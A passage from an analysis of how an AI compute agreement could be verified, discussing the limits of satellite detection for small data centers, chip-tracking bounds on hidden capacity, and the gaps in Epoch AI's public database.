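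Satellite images can still show the buildings and their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection works above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and gets worse below that. A 10 MW AI data center can fit on about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are unusual on such a small building. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW one fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

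The 10 MW figure is based on one test of image-classifying software by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The software found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable. Software that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

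Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They don't think analysts can rule out a deliberately hidden data center of 10 to 100 MW.

Chip records can put a rough limit on how much power hidden sites could draw. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. At around 1 kW each, those chips would need about 1 GW in total, whether they were in one place or hundreds. If the agreement also tracked new chips from the factory, analysts would need to search for existing hidden sites only once.

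Public databases are a poor guide to how much capacity is hidden. Epoch AI's database has an estimated coverage of 45 percent (30 to 78 percent). If the missing sites had the same computing per megawatt as those listed, the world total would be about 34 GW of IT capacity (19 to 50 GW). That total is too uncertain to use for enforcing a cap on all sites.

But a site missing from the database isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, prioritizes the largest ones and knows the United States best. It says many of the sites it misses are probably smaller than 100 MW and too obscure to appear in the news. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15 percent, but it counts chips rather than computing capacity, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Much of the difference probably comes from further research rather than from owners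 revealing secret sites.

An inspecting state should therefore compare the sites it finds with the host's declaration, not with a public list such as Epoch AI's database. A large data center may be missing from that database because nobody has researched it, but the host has to explain why a site is missing from a declaration that was supposed to include it.
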